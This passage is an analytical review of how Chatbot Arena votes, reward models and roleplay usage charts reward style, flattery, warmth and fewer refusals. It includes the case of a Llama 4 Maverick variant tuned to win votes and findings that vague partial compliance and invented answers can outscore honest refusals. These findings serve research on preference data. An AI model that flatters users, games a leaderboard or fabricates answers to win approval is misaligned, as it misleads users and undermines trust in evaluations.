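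In 2024, Arena researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang reported in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that accounting for length and formatting changed the ranking. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, because recent models seemed more expressive than older ones. Arena cautions that this analysis is also observational, and that cheerful answers may tend to be better.

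### Looking for flattery directly

One small independent analysis found no sign that flattery wins votes. Liu (2026) took the 98,000 usable battles from Arena's release of about 140,000 and measured 11 features of each answer, including its word count, its number of bullet points and a "sycophancy score". Together, the features ranked a random winning answer above a random losing one 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The sycophancy score made no detectable contribution (p = 0.72).

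With so many battles, a strong effect should have shown up if the score measured flattery well. Liu doesn't explain how the score works, but lists it among "basic text features" and says that the analysis doesn't account for what the answers mean. Such a score might detect stock phrases of praise but would probably miss an answer that calmly endorses a terrible plan. Errors in a measure also tend to make its effect look smaller. Liu's result is reasonable evidence that voters don't have a strong taste for obvious praise, but weak evidence about whether they reward agreement.

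Liu also looked at battles between models with similar overall win rates. Style features ranked the winner higher in 58.5% of these, compared with 53% for the models' overall strength and 50% for chance. Word count mattered much less in these close battles, while paragraphs and bullet points mattered more. Liu's conclusion that the top of the ranking has become a "beauty pageant" is too strong, because a figure of 58.5% leaves most of the outcome unexplained. But the result suggests that presentation can decide battles between models of similar ability.

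A better test of sycophancy should account for whether the user was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) did this for votes from Chatbot Arena and two other datasets. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the widest gaps often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The 66% win rate for agreeable answers therefore looks less alarming, since some of them won by being correct. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets.

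### What people choose in experiments

Experiments avoid much of this confusion because the researcher decides how each chatbot behaves. In one of the studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with three chatbots, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. One chatbot was sycophantic, one was neutral and one challenged them.

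The sycophantic option won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Since more than half of the participants preferred it to both alternatives, it would presumably have beaten either one in a two-way vote. On Arena's scale, winning 54.6% of two-way votes corresponds to a 32-point lead.

The sycophantic chatbot won, and the participants who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best. They were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that theirs gave the most objective advice.

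*From Preference Data to Personalization* cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues showing that people can also prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with others. Yet when asked what they want, people mention truthfulness more often than almost anything else, as *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* reports.

The effect is much fainter in Arena's votes, probably in part because the measures are cruder than an experiment in which one chatbot is sycophantic by design. The setting also differs. The experiment's participants were choosing a chatbot for further conversation, while an Arena voter has usually seen one answer from each model and often wants help with software. A request for a sorting function may give a model little to validate. The effect of warmth in companion chat and roleplay is a separate question, because people there may want the model mainly for its company.

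A single vote also can't show how people feel about a flattering model after a month, since they may enjoy one compliment but object to constant flattery. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o, a closed model, amid complaints that it flattered users and agreed with them too much.

### The two Llama 4 Mavericks

The best-known case of a model built to appeal to Arena's voters came from an open-weight family, Llama 4. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on Chatbot Arena. A different model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, had earned that place. Meta's announcement did describe the high scorer as an experimental chat version, but this was easy to miss. People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that it didn't behave like the model on the site.

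Meta said it tried many custom variants and that this one was optimised for chat. LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preferences. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, tightened its rules and added the released version to the ranking, where it first appeared around 32nd.

Findeis and colleagues used the published battles to compare the two models after the experimental one was no longer available. They gave the released Maverick the same prompts and asked their annotator which answer showed more of each trait. A strength of 1 means that the experimental version showed more of the trait every time.

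| Trait | Strength in the experimental version, compared with the released one |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.97 |
| Bold and italics | 0.96 |
| Enthusiasm | 0.95 |
| Complimenting the user's question | 0.92 |
| Friendliness | 0.92 |
| Expressing emotion | 0.87 |
| Empathy | 0.84 |
| Formal language | -0.37 |
| Conciseness | -0.75 |

The 0.92 for complimenting the user here and the 0.02 from the votes measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that Meta overshot. The 0.02 reflects how well compliments predict which answer a voter picks. The 0.92 reflects how reliably one model compliments the user more than the other does, and it doesn't depend on voters. If two models were identical except that one began every answer with "Great question!", the strength for compliments would be close to 1 even if every voter skipped the first line. The number also doesn't measure the size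 of the difference, because one extra compliment per answer counts the same as five.

The experimental version was more flattering, warmer and showier in nearly every answer. The comparison can't show which of those traits won the votes, because they all changed together. The experimental version's answers were also much longer and more heavily formatted, and the other evidence suggests that voters like both, so it might have ranked well without any compliments.

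Caoui's data suggest that measured style explains only part of the gap in appeal between the experimental and released versions of Maverick. Of the nine Meta models in the study, the experimental version wrote the longest answers and had the most positive tone. After adjustment for length, formatting and tone, its estimated appeal was still higher than the released version's, though lower than that of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024. The remaining gap could be due to better answers, or to charm that the analysis didn't measure.

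The episode shows that a major developer of open models believed a chatty, enthusiastic manner would do well with Arena's voters, and built a version with that manner. It didn't release that version to the public, so the people who downloaded Maverick got a plainer model than the one that had won the votes.

### How much each trait is worth

The strengths from the votes convert roughly into rating points. Suppose that a model always shows more of a trait than its opponent whenever the trait applies, and that it wins half of all other battles. Its overall share of decisive votes is then:

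share of votes won = (1 + strength) / 2

Structured formatting, with a strength of 0.17, gives a 58.5% win rate, or about 60 rating points. Agreement gives 52%, or 14 points, and compliments, friendliness and empathy each give 51%, or 7 points. These figures are closer to upper limits than to forecasts, because they are calculated as if every correlation were causal and the opponent never adopted the same habit.

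The economists' estimates control for some of the overlap between traits. In Fradkin and colleagues' model, tripling the length of an answer adds 68 points, a table adds 28, emojis add 17 and a positive tone adds 7. Caoui's final estimate for positive tone is 9 points.

Of the three traits, voters most clearly favour showy formatting, although much of its advantage comes from the length that usually goes with it. They favour warmth only slightly. Flattery in the form of compliments has at most a small effect, and Liu found none. Flattery in the form of agreement does better where it comes up, but some of those wins went to answers that were right to agree. The experiments suggest that sycophancy influences people more in personal conversations than in typical Arena battles.

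The votes behind these estimates date from July 2025 or earlier, and tastes may have changed since. If they haven't, even the weak preferences could affect a model's rank near the top, where scores are close. But a developer would gain more from fuller, more accurate answers than from compliments.

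## Do voters punish models that refuse?

Yes, voters punish refusals heavily. On Arena, responses that declined a request on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary answers. Refusals are uncommon, though, so they hurt a model's overall ranking far less than its chances in a single battle. They matter more when a developer trains on the votes, because a small number of votes against refusals can make a model less likely to refuse in general.

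The 8% comes from *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), an analysis of 49,938 Arena battles, each with one prompt and two answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labelled the rest. The classifier was right 88% of the time on labelled answers it had not seen. Refusals decline the task, while disclaimers raise a concern but still attempt it. Both are labelled ethical if the request seems harmful, illegal or inappropriate, and technical if the model lacks the information or the ability. For example, a model gives a technical refusal when it declines to state today's gold price because it can't look it up.

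Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, a companion paper on the same battles, gives these results:

| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.1% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.6% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

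Ethical refusals lost more than six times as often as they won, and technical refusals about three times as often. Against ordinary answers, win rates fell to 4% for ethical refusals and 13% for technical ones. Pasch suggests that voters are harder on ethical refusals because these refusals imply that the user has asked for something wrong, while technical ones only report a limitation. That's plausible, but voters didn't give reasons for their votes.

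Voters didn't seem to mind an objection as long as an answer followed it. Ethical disclaimers did about as well as ordinary answers in the raw counts. After Pasch adjusted for length and for similarity to the prompt, disclaimers lowered the win rate by 6 percentage points, while ethical refusals lowered it by 32 and technical refusals by 20.

The 41% of votes that were ties are harder to interpret, because some of those voters had probably received two refusals and others may have thought the refusal was fair. Excluding ties, ethical refusals won about 14% of votes.

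### How refusing compares with everything else voters dislike

Pasch set out to study refusals, so the results can't show whether voters care more about refusing than about other traits, such as formatting. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven preference datasets with a method that identifies traits automatically. For Arena, they used two public releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 battles, keeping only English conversations and removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding.

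The method first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then processes the difference. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few building blocks called features. Here it had 32 features but could use only about four for each pair of answers. That limit pushes the network towards features that capture common, recognisable differences, such as one answer having more headings. A feature's value is positive if the first answer shows more of the trait and negative if the second does.

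The features are only numbers at this point, so in the second step a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes how the two answers differ. Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if the results match the feature's values better than expected by chance.

The votes come in at the third step, a regression that estimates how each feature relates to winning:

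P(first answer wins) = σ(α + β × D + γ × L)

D is 1 if the first answer shows more of the trait and 0 if the second does. L is the difference in word count, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The regression estimates α, β and γ from the votes. Movva and colleagues report how much the first answer's chance of winning changes when the trait moves from the second answer to the first, with length held constant. Controlling for length matters because refusals are usually short and voters like long answers.

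On Arena, 22 features had reliable descriptions, and seven of those predicted votes. Refusing had the largest effect, at -31 percentage points. Cautious, noncommittal framing came next at -21, which fits other studies that found Arena voters dislike hedging. Headings, lists and bold text added 19 points. Answers with no sexual content lost 14 points compared with answers that had some.

The features also captured most of what was predictable about the votes. Their improvement over random guessing was 93% of that achieved by a reward model trained on the full text of the answers. Movva and colleagues caution that all of these effects are correlations, and add that a model in training will learn a correlation whether or not it is causal.

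Other groups of judges viewed refusals differently. The features below come from separate analyses with different prompts, so the effect sizes aren't strictly comparable, but whether each effect is positive or negative is informative.

| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | -31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | -14 |
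| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | -34 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils a request that breaks content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 |

Anthropic built HH-RLHF to train an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, so its judges had to consider harm, which Arena doesn't ask its visitors to do. Even so, HH-RLHF's judges marked down answers that deflected or expressed uncertainty instead of replying directly. Those answers lost 14 points, as much as answers that went along with a violent or illegal request.

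Developers of open models often mix several of these datasets. Movva and colleagues point out that combining Arena with HH-RLHF trains a model on contradictory preferences about when to refuse, and that the usual training methods cannot detect the conflict. When the model refuses may then depend on something as arbitrary as how many examples each dataset contributes.

### What refusals cost in rating points

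It is easy to misread the 31 points as a fall from a 50% chance of winning to 19%. In fact, they are the gap between battles in which an answer refuses and battles in which its rival does. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers, so these two situations mirror each other. If a refusing answer wins a share w of the votes, an answer facing a refusal wins 1 - w, and:

w - (1 - w) = -0.31, so w = 0.345

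A refusing answer therefore wins about 34.5% of decisive votes. Now take a model that refuses in 5% of its battles and is evenly matched in the rest. Its overall win rate is:

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.345 = 0.492

By Arena's formula, a 49.2% win rate puts a model about 5 points behind its rivals.

The calculation assumes that the rival always answers when this model refuses, that refusing causes the lost votes, and that ties can be ignored. It probably understates how many votes refusing loses. The 31-point figure is adjusted for length, but a refusal is usually shorter than the answer it competes with, and voters penalise shorter responses too. The feature also includes some half-hearted answers. It was active in 16% of Arena pairs, while a separate check by an AI judge found explicit refusals in only 8.8%.

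Ethical refusals won about 14% of decisive votes in Pasch's raw counts, which give a higher estimate. The table shows the rating points lost under both estimates.

| Share of decisive battles in which the model refuses | Cost based on Movva and colleagues | Cost based on Pasch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3 |
| 5% | 5 | 13 |
| 10% | 11 | 25 |
| 20% | 22 | 51 |

Refusals are rare in ordinary use, which is some reason to worry less about their effect on the overall ranking. In Pasch's data, only 2.6% of answers were ethical refusals, a rate that would lower a model's score by between 3 and 7 points. The effect also depends on how often a model refuses when its rivals don't, since leading models that all decline the same requests don't fall behind one another because of it.

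But scores at the top of the ranking are so close that 5 points could move a model up several places. Refusing less is also one of the easier ways to gain those points, since the model doesn't have to become more capable.

### What a model learns from the same votes

A rating averages over every battle, so rare kinds of prompt barely affect it. But a reward model used in training scores the answers to each prompt separately. If refusals tend to lose in the votes, the reward model can learn to score them lower on every harmful request, even if such requests were rare on Arena.

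Movva and colleagues tested this by training a reward model, based on Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B, on Arena votes. They then ran it on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model gives its highest score to the best of several answers. On the safety questions, it chose correctly 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A score so far below chance means it had learned to prefer the unsafe answers.

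The researchers then looked for the votes responsible. They took the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, where one answer typically refused and the other produced unsafe content, and swapped the winner and loser. After they flipped 1,000 labels, accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%. Scores on the rest of the test, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

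The repair is only partial, because a reward model that gets 46.2% of safety questions right still gets most of them wrong. The researchers also didn't use the reward model to train a chatbot. But the result suggests that much of the damage came from a small group of votes, which a developer can find and correct with little effort. It also helps explain why a developer might add safety examples to Arena votes, as NVIDIA did when it trained the judge for its Nemotron models.

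Chatbots trained on arena votes can change in the same direction, as one did in the RSI Arena experiment. Movva and colleagues also cite earlier findings that training on Arena data made models less safe.

The same 1,000 flipped labels moved 16 of the 30 models in the comparison by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer and higher-ranked models tended to lose the most points, which suggests that they refused less often.

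These shifts are much larger than the 5 or 13 points calculated above, partly because flipping a label turns a loss into a win instead of just removing a penalty. Leaving out maths and coding also gave sensitive prompts more weight than they have in Arena's full ranking, where the same correction would presumably move scores less.

The adjustment assumes that refusing was right in all 1,000 cases. Movva and colleagues checked that high values of the feature corresponded to correct refusals of toxic requests. But the four examples they print are all requests for fiction, mostly sexual or grotesque, and developers disagree about whether models should refuse some of that material. The adjusted ranking therefore reflects one view of what models should refuse, just as the original reflects the voters' view.

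### Disliking a refusal and wanting the harmful answer

Some refusals are mistakes, and voters who punish them give developers useful information. Pasch notes that models refused many prompts that OpenAI's automated moderation tool did not flag as unsafe, including dark humour, hypothetical scenarios and questions about cheating in video games.

Voters also seem to recognise, to some extent, when a refusal is justified. In Pasch's analysis, refusals did better when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content. They also did better when they were detailed and addressed the specific request. Much of the penalty may therefore fall on stock phrases and needless caution, which a developer could reduce without making the model more likely to do harm.

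But some votes are hard to explain that way. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted Arena prompts into a tree of increasingly specific skills and ranked 64 models separately at each branch. On one branch, about ethical communication in sensitive contexts, two small early models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of the prompts on that branch were toxic requests. The stronger models refused them, the weaker ones complied, and voters tended to prefer the toxic answers.

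Even this doesn't prove that voters wanted the harmful content, because the alternative was no answer at all. A better test is to compare two models that both answered. Movva and colleagues did so for sexual content, by removing every pair that contained an explicit refusal. The 14-point disadvantage for answers without it remained. So some Arena voters do prefer sexual content for its own sake, which isn't surprising if they asked for an erotic story. (A closely related feature, for producing explicit content instead of refusing, had no significant effect. The machine-written descriptions are only rough summaries of the features, which may be why the two results don't fit together neatly.)

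An experiment can separate the motive for a request from the way the model responds. For Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 people in the United States put questions to a chatbot while playing the part of someone with either a harmless or a malicious motive. The wording of the question stayed the same. Each participant then saw responses written in advance, which followed one of five strategies:

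- a flat refusal;
- a refusal with a reason;
- a refusal that offered related information instead;
- partial compliance, meaning general information without details that someone could act on, and without any statement of refusal;
- a full answer.

Across 3,840 ratings, people liked full answers best, whatever motive they had been given. They rated flat refusals lowest on most measures. Of the four alternatives to a full answer, they liked partial compliance best. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

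The ratings show that people like to get an answer and react badly to being turned away, which is enough to produce the pattern in Arena's votes. But they aren't evidence that people like being helped to do harm, because Zheng and colleagues had screened every response, including the full answers, to make sure it contained nothing harmful. The participants were also only pretending to have bad intentions, and some may not have stayed in character.

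Partial compliance, as the researchers define it, seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, so users may not realise that the model is holding something back. A refusal with a reason was less popular but more open about what the model was doing, so a developer who chose between the two by popularity would choose the less candid one.

In the experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (made-up answers), and least satisfied with technical refusals. Adding an explanation to an occasional refusal raised its average satisfaction score from 1.23 to 1.91, but overall satisfaction stayed slightly below that of people who saw no refusals. If voters behave the same way, a model that doesn't know something will do better by inventing an answer than by admitting that it doesn't know. Movva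 and colleagues' data on Arena votes offer a small piece of evidence against this, since models gained nothing by claiming they could make images instead of saying they couldn't.

### AI judges are more forgiving

Many developers train against an AI judge instead of human votes, and this choice considerably affects how refusals are scored. Pasch had two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, judge the same Arena battles as the human voters. After adjustment for length and similarity to the prompt, ethical refusals lowered the win rate by 32 points with human voters, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. Technical refusals lowered it by 20 points with both human voters and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama.

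Pasch calls this a moderation bias and attributes it to the judges' training. Their developers taught them to decline harmful requests, so they may treat refusal as a sign of quality. An open model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts would therefore face less pressure to stop refusing than one trained on Arena visitors' votes. Pasch takes no position on whose judgement is better.

Dedicated reward models differ in how they score refusals. Zheng and colleagues tested five popular ones, along with GPT-4o as a judge. When the user's motive was malicious, several of them gave flat refusals their highest score. On a set of openly harmful prompts, two others scored full answers higher regardless of the motive. Partial compliance, which people preferred to any kind of refusal, often received the lowest scores. A small developer who downloads a reward model may therefore adopt a policy on refusals without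 choosing it.

### Whether refusals drive people away

Votes capture a reaction at one moment, while rankings based on usage depend on whether people stay, and there the evidence is more mixed. In *RAW*, published in November, Kireyev (2026) used the randomness in how language models write. The same model may refuse a prompt one day and answer a nearly identical one the next, so chance partly decides which users get a refusal. Kireyev compared how often users who got a refusal and users who got an answer sent another message, adjusting for the prompt's content and risk.

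The data came from two public collections of conversations and covered 15 models, some in both collections. Thirteen of the estimates were precise enough to use. In seven, a refusal made people less likely to continue the conversation, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and the drops for the next two versions were 13.4 and then 9.8 points.

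People whose requests Koala-13B refused were 21 points less likely to send another message. When Kireyev compared similar prompts, the gap fell to 3 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does. Differences between prompts distort Arena's votes less because both answers respond to the same prompt, although a model that refuses may also differ from its rival in other ways.

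Wording seems to matter here too. One version of GPT-4 Turbo lost 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones, which fits Pasch's finding that voters prefer detailed refusals.

Continuing a conversation isn't a sign of satisfaction. In one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, people seemed more likely to carry on after a refusal, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Kireyev found that 78% of their follow-up messages containing text repeated the refused request or pushed it further. Anyone judging the model by usage would count those messages in its favour. Kireyev also warns that both collections attract enthusiasts and people testing the models, so the figures may not apply to ordinary consumer products.

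Open models can benefit when their competitors refuse. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses Arena votes to model how people choose between models when some of them may refuse. Closed models gave better answers overall but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete with them on risky prompts. In the paper's model, requiring every developer to follow the same refusal policy could strengthen the closed models' position. An open developer that can't match the best closed models on quality therefore has a commercial reason to make its own models refuse less.

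## What do roleplay rankings reward, and is emotional attunement part of it?

Roleplay rankings seem to reward vivid, substantial replies and characters with a consistent personality. Rankings based on usage also reward low prices and loose content rules. Emotional attunement, meaning recognising a user's feelings and responding appropriately, may matter less than expected. A comparison of 53 pairs of roleplay models found no clear link between a model's empathy and how many users came back. But the evidence is thin, because one of the main community rankings has only a few hundred voters and the best data on what keeps people coming back dates from 2023.

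### How much of open models' work is roleplay

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. The team works at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled, with programming second. By late 2025, open-weight models carried roughly a third of all traffic.

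The mix of uses varies a lot between developers. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of the traffic to DeepSeek, the most heavily used family of open models. Programming and technology made up over 80% of the traffic to Anthropic's closed Claude models, and roleplay made up very little. Roleplay was about 33% of the traffic to Chinese open models as a group.

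The researchers worked from category labels and never saw the conversations. OpenRouter ran a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses through Google's text classifier, which read up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and returned categories such as "Roleplaying Games". OpenRouter discarded labels with confidence below 0.5, and the researchers left a miscellaneous category out of most of their analyses. The 52% is therefore probably a share of the traffic the classifier could categorize, and it covers only the months since May 2025, when labelling began.

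The sample also wasn't typical of all users. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, OpenRouter classifies prompts only from people who agree to it in return for a discount. That favours people who care more about price than privacy, and writers of erotic fiction could be in either group. The study also leaves out models that people run on their own computers, which is how many hobbyists use them. Roleplay is clearly a major use of open models, but the 52% figure covers only one service in one year.

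Nearly 60% of roleplay tokens fell under roleplaying games, about 16% under resources for writers and about 15% under adult content. The adult share may be an underestimate, because the classification could miss stories that turn explicit after their first 1,000 characters.

### What a usage chart counts besides preference

Long stories inflate token counts more than one might guess. Suppose that each exchange adds t tokens to a story and that the software resends the whole story every time. After n exchanges, the total is:

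tokens counted = t × n × (n + 1) / 2

At 300 tokens per exchange, a story of 100 exchanges adds about 1.5 million tokens to the chart. Ten stories of 10 exchanges each contain the same amount of writing but add only 165,000. Real software drops the oldest text once a story exceeds the model's memory, which slows the growth. Even so, a model that suits long stories will look far more popular than one that suits short ones.

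Price matters too. Aubakirova and colleagues describe hobbyists as very sensitive to cost and place roleplay among the cheap, high-volume uses. They also report that xAI's traffic was overwhelmingly programming until late November 2025, when some consumer apps began offering its model for free, and roleplay's share then rose noticeably. Across all models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, but this comparison hides much of the effect of price because more expensive models are often better.

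The study's other explanation for the popularity of open models is lighter content filtering. That is plausible, given how strongly people react to refusals, but the study didn't test it. Without the text of the conversations, nobody could check whether users had left a closed model because it refused to continue a scene. Stricter rules also hadn't driven everyone away, since closed models still held about 42% of roleplay traffic late in 2025, down from about 70% in May.

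The companies that build roleplay apps also influence the totals. In May 2026, OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings* listed apps rather than models. Janitor AI, a site where people create characters and chat with them, came first with 31.2 billion tokens, half of the list's total. SillyTavern, a chat program for enthusiasts that connects to any model, was second with 8.5 billion. If an app of Janitor AI's size changed the model it suggests to new users, usage of the newly suggested model could rise sharply before many of them had compared it with any other.

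### What roleplay voters choose

Votes avoid some of these problems, because the voter compares two replies and pays for neither. *RP-Bench*, a benchmark by the developer LeviTheWeasel, collected 2,013 votes from 338 people on 20 models. Most votes compared single replies. AI judges also score the models on craft, including keeping to the story's point of view and tense and not controlling the user's character.

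The benchmark's main finding is that the judges and the voters disagree. The reported rank correlations between the community ranking and the judges' rankings range from -0.31 to -0.07, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and -1 means the opposite order. According to the summary, leading closed models follow rules best but trail on engagement, while voters favour Gemma 4 26B, an open model, along with models from Mistral and Google's Gemini family.

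The data support a weaker claim, because a rank correlation of -0.31 across 20 models is compatible with no relationship at all. It would need to reach about 0.45 in either direction before chance became an unlikely explanation. The margins of error on the community ratings are about 260 points wide, and the benchmark lists the top group as a statistical tie. Claude Opus, one of the models said to trail, doesn't appear to have been included in the community vote.

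In a separate test, 116 people cast 434 votes on whole 12-turn scenes instead of single replies, and the ranking of the models changed. The table shows some of the models included in both tests.

| Model | Rating from single replies | Rating from whole scenes | AI judge's score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 1534 | 1519 | 4.29 |
| Mistral Small Creative | 1534 | 1536 | 4.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1529 | 1372 | 4.14 |
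| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1513 | 1550 | 4.42 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1483 | 1483 | 3.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1472 | 1552 | 4.34 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from near the top to last place, and GPT-4.1 moved up to fifth. The votes on whole scenes agreed moderately with the AI judge (correlation 0.495), and a correlation this strong would rarely arise by chance. *RP-Bench* concludes that votes on single replies measure snap reactions, while votes on whole scenes measure sustained roleplay.

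That conclusion makes sense, because a striking first paragraph can win a vote even if the model has lost track of basic facts about the character by the tenth. But the samples are tiny. The top model, Claude Opus 4.7, had 26 votes, and its error range of 1416 to 1847 overlapped with that of the last-place model. The scenes also started from prompts designed to make models fail, so they may have favoured reliable models more than ordinary roleplay would.

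When the developer reran 168 of the AI judges' comparisons with the two replies in the opposite order, the verdict flipped in 64% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The scores that the judges gave to each session separately are therefore more useful for the ranking than their head-to-head verdicts.

RoleCall Studios, a roleplay software company, runs a benchmark called PlotPoints with similar aims. It scores models on staying in character, keeping a scene coherent over many turns, prose quality and not taking over the user's character. It also measures willingness, meaning how far a model will go along with sexual or graphically violent scenes. In the first round, voters judged single replies from 11 models blind, and in the second they judged full sessions with 20 models. By the fourth round, the benchmark covered 71 models, 58 of which had been tested for willingness.

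PlotPoints publishes willingness and writing quality as separate scores. This is sensible, because in a combined score, willingness could make up for dull prose. A reader looking for a model for adult fiction will still check both scores, so willingness attracts users even though it doesn't count toward the writing score. RoleCall Studios tests only models available through OpenRouter, because home setups differ too much for a fair comparison. This excludes many of the derivative models that hobbyists make.

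### Why users regard these as skills

People who write with these models can reasonably argue that such rankings measure craft, and that a general assistant's good manners can interfere with it. Suppose a user writes that his character reaches for the door. If the model replies that the character opens it, sees the guard and apologises, it has made three decisions that were the user's to make. Roleplayers call this a violation of the user's agency, and it spoils the game much as a friend would by moving your chess pieces. A model that interrupts a murder mystery with a reminder that murder is wrong fails differently, by treating the character's conduct as the author's.

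Some evidence suggests that being a good assistant and playing a villain are different skills. Neurohive's *Which AI Can Play a Villain* describes a test of 17 models in which GLM-4.6, an open model, played villains best, although it ranked only tenth on Arena. Claude Opus 4.1, which tied for first on Arena, came thirteenth in the test. The models tended to replace subtle manipulation with crude aggression. Neurohive concludes that the skills of a good chat assistant actively hinder the portrayal of malicious characters.

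That is slightly overstated. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tied for first on Arena, came fourth at playing villains. GLM-4.6 was only 25 points behind Claude Opus 4.1 on Arena, so it should win 46% of decisive votes between the two.

The users' case is strongest when an adult knows the story is fiction and has chosen what happens in it. A model that pushes a slow romance into explicit sex then overrides the user's choices as much as one that refuses or lectures. The case is weaker when it is unclear whether the user is writing fiction. Someone who tells a companion character about a terrible day at work may be playing a part or describing their real day.

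### What happens when engagement is the score

Chai, an app for chatting with characters, is an early example of a company optimising directly for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, an open model, on novels and other literature. They then trained a small reward model on records of what Chai's users did after each reply.

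The reward model learned from users' behavior, so nobody had to rate replies. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking, but not if the user pressed the button for a different answer. For each new message, the chatbot wrote several candidate replies, usually four, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. The chatbot itself stayed the same, so any gain came from choosing among replies it would have written anyway.

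According to the paper's abstract, this lengthened conversations by up to 70%, but the largest gain in the detailed results is 54%, in a test that also switched to a different chatbot. The team measured retention, the share of people still using the app after a given time, in groups of at least 10,000 new users. The table compares three versions of the reward model with no reward model.

| The reward model predicted that the user would... | Change in conversation length | Change in retention after 30 days |
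|---|---|---|
| keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 users would have stayed for a month anyway, a 30% gain means that 13 did.

Of the three versions, the one that was best at prolonging conversations was the worst at bringing people back. Perhaps some replies keep a conversation going without giving much pleasure, for instance by ending on another question. Whatever the reason, a ranking that measures engagement by tokens may favour a different model from one that measures it by returning users.

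Explicit ratings were a poor guide to what kept users talking. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84% of the replies they rated, and reward models trained on these ratings lengthened conversations by only 1% to 10%. A company that wants to keep its users therefore learns more from their behaviour than from their ratings. But behaviour doesn't reveal why they stayed, so a lonely person who can't stop looks the same in this data as a novelist enjoying her hobby.

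### Which traits bring people back

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations*, looked for the traits behind user retention. Between July and November 2023, they tested models based on two open families, LLaMA and Mistral, on a public roleplay platform. They kept 53 pairs in which one model had retained more users than the other on at least six days out of seven, and sampled 1,000 conversations from each model.

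They scored every model on nine traits. Software measured four of them, such as the average length of a reply. GPT-4 judged the other five, including empathy, from 100 five-turn excerpts per model. For each trait, the researchers calculated the average difference between the stronger and the weaker model:

d = average of (score of the stronger model - score of the weaker model)

They then randomly swapped the labels "stronger" and "weaker" within pairs, repeating this 100,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

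| Linked to higher retention | No clear link |
|---|---|
| Longer replies | Varied vocabulary |
| Descriptions of actions and surroundings | Consistency with the character's biography |
| Expressing the character's own feelings and opinions | Empathy with the user's emotions |
| Consistency with the character's personality | Taking the initiative |
| Repetition between one reply and the next | |

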